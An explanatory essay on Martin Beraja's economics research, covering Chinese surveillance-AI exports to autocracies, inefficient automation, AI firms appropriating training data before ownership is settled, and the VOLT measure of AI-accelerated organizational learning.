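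Autocracies and weak democracies are also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raises the chance of a deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Beraja and his coauthors find no such pattern for mature democracies or for purchases from the United States.

The comparison with other technologies is rough. The AI deals come from announcements, while the other figures come from official trade statistics, whose categories for "frontier" technology include steam turbines. The authors therefore look mainly at whether two countries trade at all, not how much. American companies might also avoid publicizing sales to autocracies, but leaving out the United States gives similar results.

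Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. This is a correlation, and the authors do not claim that the technology caused the decline. They suggest that a government tightening its control may both buy surveillance systems and weaken elections. Purchases from the United States during unrest are associated with a similar, though less precisely estimated, decline, which fits that explanation.

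The Chinese state also supports its AI companies in other ways, including tax breaks, subsidies and government venture capital funds, which invest public money in young companies. Beraja, Yang, Yuchtman and Wenwei Peng studied these funds in "Government as Venture Capitalists in AI", a 2024 working paper published in a journal the next year. Such support makes China's export advantage harder to explain, because several of these policies, and not only police demand, could have produced it.

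### Surveillance as a kind of pollution

In July 2024, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) argued for regulation in a commentary for Project Syndicate, to which Kao contributed. They wrote that people may lose civil liberties and political rights because of surveillance AI, and that in this respect it is "not unlike pollution". Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. A company and a foreign police force may both gain from a sale that harms the people under surveillance, just as a factory and its customers may both gain from a deal that pollutes the neighbors' air.

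Facial recognition can also benefit consumers and businesses, so Beraja and colleagues call for carefully designed rules rather than a ban. They want the technology to spread without helping governments become more autocratic. In the export paper, they suggest existing trade rules as models, including those for military technology with civilian uses and for goods made with child labor. The child labor comparison applies to harm during production, since a company may have trained its software on data that a government collected for repression.

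The comparison with pollution has limits, because pollution is usually an unwanted by-product that a government can reduce by taxing or restricting the polluter, while governments often buy surveillance technology themselves and may do so to control the population. Rules would therefore have to come from exporting countries, and China has little obvious reason to restrict an industry it has promoted. If only some exporters imposed limits, buyers could turn to others. The authors recognize part of this problem when they write that countries must be able to commit credibly to enforcing the rules, but they do not propose a way to do so.

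## Automation, property rights and AI inside firms

In "Inefficient Automation" (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue that companies automate too fast. Economists do not usually treat a lost job as a market failure the way they treat pollution, because when a machine lowers a worker's pay, the money goes to someone else, such as shareholders or customers. Beraja and Zorzi base their argument on the fact that displaced workers take a long time to move into new occupations and cannot borrow against their future earnings in the meantime.

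Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year while she retrains, but she earns an extra $10,500 next year because the economy is more productive (the numbers are invented). If she could borrow $10,000 at 5 percent interest, she could repay the loan from the extra earnings and lose nothing. If no bank will lend to her, she has to cut her spending by $10,000 this year, and the extra money arrives when she needs it less. Companies compare the cost of machines with the profit from them, so they don't take this hardship into account when they automate.

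Slower automation reduces future output somewhat, but it leaves displaced workers with more income in the years when they are short of money. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should slow automation even if it does not aim to reduce inequality. The case for doing so is weaker where the government can give money directly to displaced workers, because they then need to borrow less.

Governments can slow automation by taxing it. Nevada already has an excise tax on companies that connect passengers with driverless cars. Beraja and Zorzi's argument does not justify a permanent tax of this kind, because their reason for intervening disappears once displaced workers have settled into new jobs.

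In "Fast and Slow Technological Transitions" (2024), Beraja, Rodrigo Adão and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar argue that an economy adjusts more slowly when a new technology needs skills unlike those most workers have. Much of the change then happens only as younger people train for the new work.

In *Generalized Disruption*, a chapter for an NBER conference on AI and political economy, Beraja and Yuchtman (2025) argue that the case for intervention is weaker for generative AI than for industrial robots and driverless vehicles, because generative AI threatens better-paid office workers, while the other technologies mostly threaten people on low or middle incomes. They do not explain why pay matters, but the reason is probably that a lawyer who loses her job is more likely than a truck driver to have savings or be able to borrow.

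The distinction is not clear-cut. Among the workers most at risk from generative AI, Beraja and Yuchtman list customer service agents, who are often not well paid, and junior analysts, who have had little time to save. They also cite an estimate by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that language models could affect up to 80 percent of American workers, at every wage level. The original argument applies in full to many of these people. Beraja and Yuchtman also expect well-paid workers to have more political influence, so governments may face the most pressure to help these workers, for whom the economic case for intervention is weakest.

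### Taking a resource first and settling ownership later

The companies that built large language models copied enormous amounts of text from the internet, mostly without asking or paying. *The New York Times* and many other copyright holders sued OpenAI, which replied that its copying was "fair use", an American legal doctrine that permits some unlicensed use of copyrighted work. In *Turning Straw into Gold*, Beraja and Yuchtman (2024) asked why a company would risk being sued when it could have bought the rights first.

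Part of their answer is that an innovator who has found a use for an overlooked resource "tips their hand" by asking for permission and offering to pay, because the owner learns that the resource is valuable and can demand more. The owner will accept a low price if the project is barely profitable, since the innovator can credibly threaten to walk away. But if the project is hugely profitable, the owner knows that the innovator will go ahead with or without a deal.

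Negotiation also takes time, and a rival may act first. In the 2024 model, an innovator prefers a dispute only if negotiating both causes delay and reveals the resource's value. When both conditions hold, innovators with groundbreaking technologies take the resource and fight over it later, while those with modest improvements sign contracts.

In the 2025 chapter, Beraja and Yuchtman list other resources that AI could make valuable before anyone has settled who owns them, including genetic data, the low-altitude airspace that delivery drones need, and recordings of birdsong. They also note that the output of language models has become training data for other companies' models, and they find it ironic that OpenAI has tried to stop its Chinese rival DeepSeek from using material without permission.

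In *Growth at the Resource Frontier*, a July 2026 working paper, Beraja and Yuchtman turned the idea into a theory of economic growth. They define appropriation as taking and using a resource before it is clear who owns it. The main version of the new model leaves out haggling. An innovator can recognize the owner's claim and pay the full market price, or take the resource and wait for the owner to notice. A court or regulator then decides who keeps it. The innovator earns the same profit from the product either way, so the choice depends only on the resource.

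Let *P* be the price of the resource, *r* the yearly discount rate, *d* the rate at which owners notice (so that noticing takes 1/*d* years on average), *w* the innovator's chance of winning the dispute, and *f* the penalty for losing, as a share of what the resource is still worth. If the yearly value of the resource stays constant, the expected gain from taking it instead of buying it is

*P* × [1 − *d*/(*r* + *d*) × (1 − *w*)(1 + *f*)].

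The innovator saves the whole price. The fraction *d*/(*r* + *d*) is the share of the resource's value that comes after the owner notices, and (1 − *w*)(1 + *f*) is the expected loss on each dollar of that share. If the result is positive, the innovator takes the resource.

In an invented example, the resource is worth $10 million a year forever and the discount rate is 5 percent, so the formula gives a purchase price of $200 million.

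| Chance of winning | Penalty for losing | Average time until the owner notices | Expected gain from taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 50% | 5 years | +$56 million |
| 40% | 150% | 5 years | −$40 million |
| 20% | 50% | 5 years | +$8 million |
| 20% | 50% | 16 months | −$25 million |

An innovator who expects to lose in court may still profit from taking the resource. If the chance of winning is 20 percent, taking it is profitable when the owner needs five years to notice, but not when the owner notices in 16 months.

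Such gambles sometimes fail. In the 1880s, electric companies in New York strung wires above the streets without a clear right to the space. The 2024 draft ended this story with an October 1889 court ruling in the companies' favor, but in the 2026 paper Beraja and Yuchtman report that the companies eventually lost and that thousands of feet of wire came down in 1889.

Training data fit the theory less well than Beraja and Yuchtman suggest. In the model, the winner of a dispute owns the resource and can sell it. If OpenAI wins its fair-use cases, it will not own the newspaper articles, and any competitor will be free to copy the same text. Competition could then lead AI firms to pass on to customers much of what they save by not paying for the text. Beraja and Yuchtman use similar reasoning to exclude ideas from the theory, since appropriating an idea brings no gain when everyone else can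 use it too.

The legal outcome is also open. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with a group of authors over pirated copies of books, but the judge had already ruled that training on books could be fair use. OpenAI's cases were unresolved when the July 2026 paper appeared.

### Do secure property rights come first?

Economists have long argued that growth depends on secure property rights, because a farmer who fears that someone else will take the harvest has little reason to plant. Beraja and Yuchtman argue that innovation often comes first, making a new resource usable before anyone has defined rights to it. For example, nobody had defined rights over radio frequencies before broadcasting made them valuable. Stations began transmitting, often interfering with one another, and Congress created a licensing commission in 1927. In the model, the hope of acquiring such a resource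 can keep an economy growing even if competition removes all monopoly profit, provided the expected gain is large enough.

This challenges the standard view only in part. Innovators gamble on a dispute because they expect the courts to protect whatever they win. Where courts are weak, someone else could take the resource from them, so Beraja and Yuchtman do not expect lawless countries to innovate more. The standard view also still applies to people on the other side of the dispute. For example, writers who expect no payment may write fewer of the articles that language models learn from.

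The model leaves out that cost, which affects its advice to governments. In one standard case, it implies that innovators should win every dispute. Beraja and Yuchtman warn against reading this as a general defense of appropriation, because creators bear costs that the model ignores and litigation wastes resources. They add that innovators can improve their odds of winning by lobbying, or by building products that many consumers or the government come to rely on. They refer here to Beraja's research on dual-use technology in China, since a government may support a company because its products are useful for surveillance or war.

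Their evidence that appropriation matters for the whole economy is preliminary. To see whether appropriation regularly leads to disputes, they counted articles in ten leading American law reviews. Articles about minerals and oil came first, then radio and airspace, then data. But they treated an article as being about a dispute if it contained any word from a list that included "control", "title" and "claim", which appear in almost any legal article, so the count may mostly show when lawyers became interested in each resource.

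They also estimate that free user data account for about two thirds of operating earnings in digital advertising. Targeted ads make up 74 percent of all ads and cost about 50 percent more than others, so targeting brings in 27 percent of revenue. Dividing that by a profit margin of 40 percent gives about two thirds. The calculation attributes the whole price difference to the data and none of it to the targeting software, so the estimate is better read as an upper limit.

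The uncertainty about growth is much larger. They estimate that industries such as broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing account for between 8 and 61 percent of American growth from 1963 to 2025. The share depends on which industries are counted and how easily others could have replaced them.

The historical cases are also weak evidence because most come from industries that became large and famous. Companies that took a resource, lost in court and disappeared would be harder to find. The main example of buying instead of taking has its own weakness. DuPont needed waste from oil refineries to make synthetic materials, and the refiners clearly owned it. But Beraja and Yuchtman highlight DuPont's purchase of the oil company Conoco, which took place in 1981, when the value of oil to chemical companies was well known.

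### Learning faster inside firms

Beraja's other recent project is about what AI could do for companies' productivity. A new business has to work out its routines, and its owner has to learn whether the idea is any good. In *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies* (2026), Beraja and Eduard Talamàs, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, estimate what would happen if a technology sped up both kinds of learning.

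Some evidence suggests that AI can help with the first kind. In a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 14 percent on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. The assistant had learned practices of the best agents that nobody had written down. For the second kind, Beraja and Talamàs point to software that tests a product on simulated shoppers before a company opens.

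Their measure, which they call VOLT, is the economy's long-run output with faster learning divided by its output today. In their model it depends on how much larger mature businesses are than the average one, and how much longer they last:

VOLT = (size ratio × lifespan ratio)^0.25.

The exponent reflects diminishing returns. Doubling what all businesses know, with the same number of workers, raises output by only 19 percent.

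They take both ratios from 2023 US Census data on establishments, which are single locations such as a shop or factory. They measure size by number of employees because the data do not include output, and they calculate lifespan from the share of establishments that close at each age. Establishments that opened before 1977 have about 49 employees and an expected lifespan of 68 years, including the years they have already survived. The average establishment has about 18 employees and lasts about 10 years.

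| Years of learning skipped | Size ratio | Lifespan ratio | Long-run gain in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 9% |
| 6 | 1.22 | 1.92 | 24% |
| 11 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 37% |
| 21 | 1.59 | 3.82 | 57% |
| 47 | 2.69 | 7.00 | 108% |

The study in the last row is the source of the claim that AI could double American output. Beraja (2026) repeated the claim in the abstract for an August webinar. According to IESE's article *AI’s economic impact may lie in codifying organizational knowledge* (2026), updated in September, the study was still a working paper and the timing of any doubling was uncertain.

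The figure is an upper limit under generous assumptions. To reach it, AI would have to predict, before founders start their businesses, which ones will survive for 47 years. In the model, each business's future, including its luck, is fixed from the start, so perfect prediction is possible in principle. In reality, a restaurant may close because of a highway that nobody had planned when the restaurant opened. The calculation also assumes that there are enough good ideas to replace all the bad ones.

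Most of the gain comes from businesses lasting longer. Beraja and Talamàs assume that the same number of businesses open each year, so if each lasts seven times as long, there are eventually seven times as many. The number of workers does not change, so the average establishment would shrink from about 18 employees to fewer than three. If something else limits the number of businesses, such as a shortage of good managers, this part of the gain disappears. The size ratio alone then guarantees an increase of about 28 percent.

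Young businesses may also be small for reasons unrelated to learning. Some cannot get credit and would stay small even if they knew everything their older rivals know. Beraja and Talamàs calculate that if such obstacles act like a 20 percent tax on hiring by young businesses, the gain in output falls from 108 to 75 percent. If people worked more as wages rose, the gain could instead reach 166 percent.

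Industries rank very differently on VOLT than on measures of exposure to language models. A common exposure measure, by Eloundou and colleagues, is based on how many of an industry's tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time, while VOLT depends on how far the industry's mature businesses are ahead of the rest. Across American industries, the correlation between the two measures is only 0.1 and not statistically significant.

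Couriers have the highest VOLT, 3.4, although language models can help with relatively few of their tasks. Their oldest establishments are almost ten times the average size and last 14 times as long. In publishing, which IESE gives as an example of the opposite case, language models can do much of the work, but training and experienced staff already spread most of the useful knowledge between companies.

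VOLT is calculated without data about AI, so a high value does not mean that AI will deliver the gain. For example, an old parcel depot may be large because of its location and its place in a delivery network, which a new depot could not get from software. Beraja and Talamàs suggest that industries like parcel delivery may need robots more than language models. Their measure is most useful for showing where faster learning would be valuable if some technology could provide it.

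They also treat the failure of young businesses as a waste that better prediction could avoid, and leave out the possibility that new companies help the economy grow by driving out old ones. "The Life-Cycle of Concentrated Industries", by Beraja and Francisco Buera, studies industries that a few firms dominate. EconPapers lists it as a 2026 NBER working paper. Its subject matters for the VOLT estimates, which assume that companies do not gain more power to raise prices as they age.
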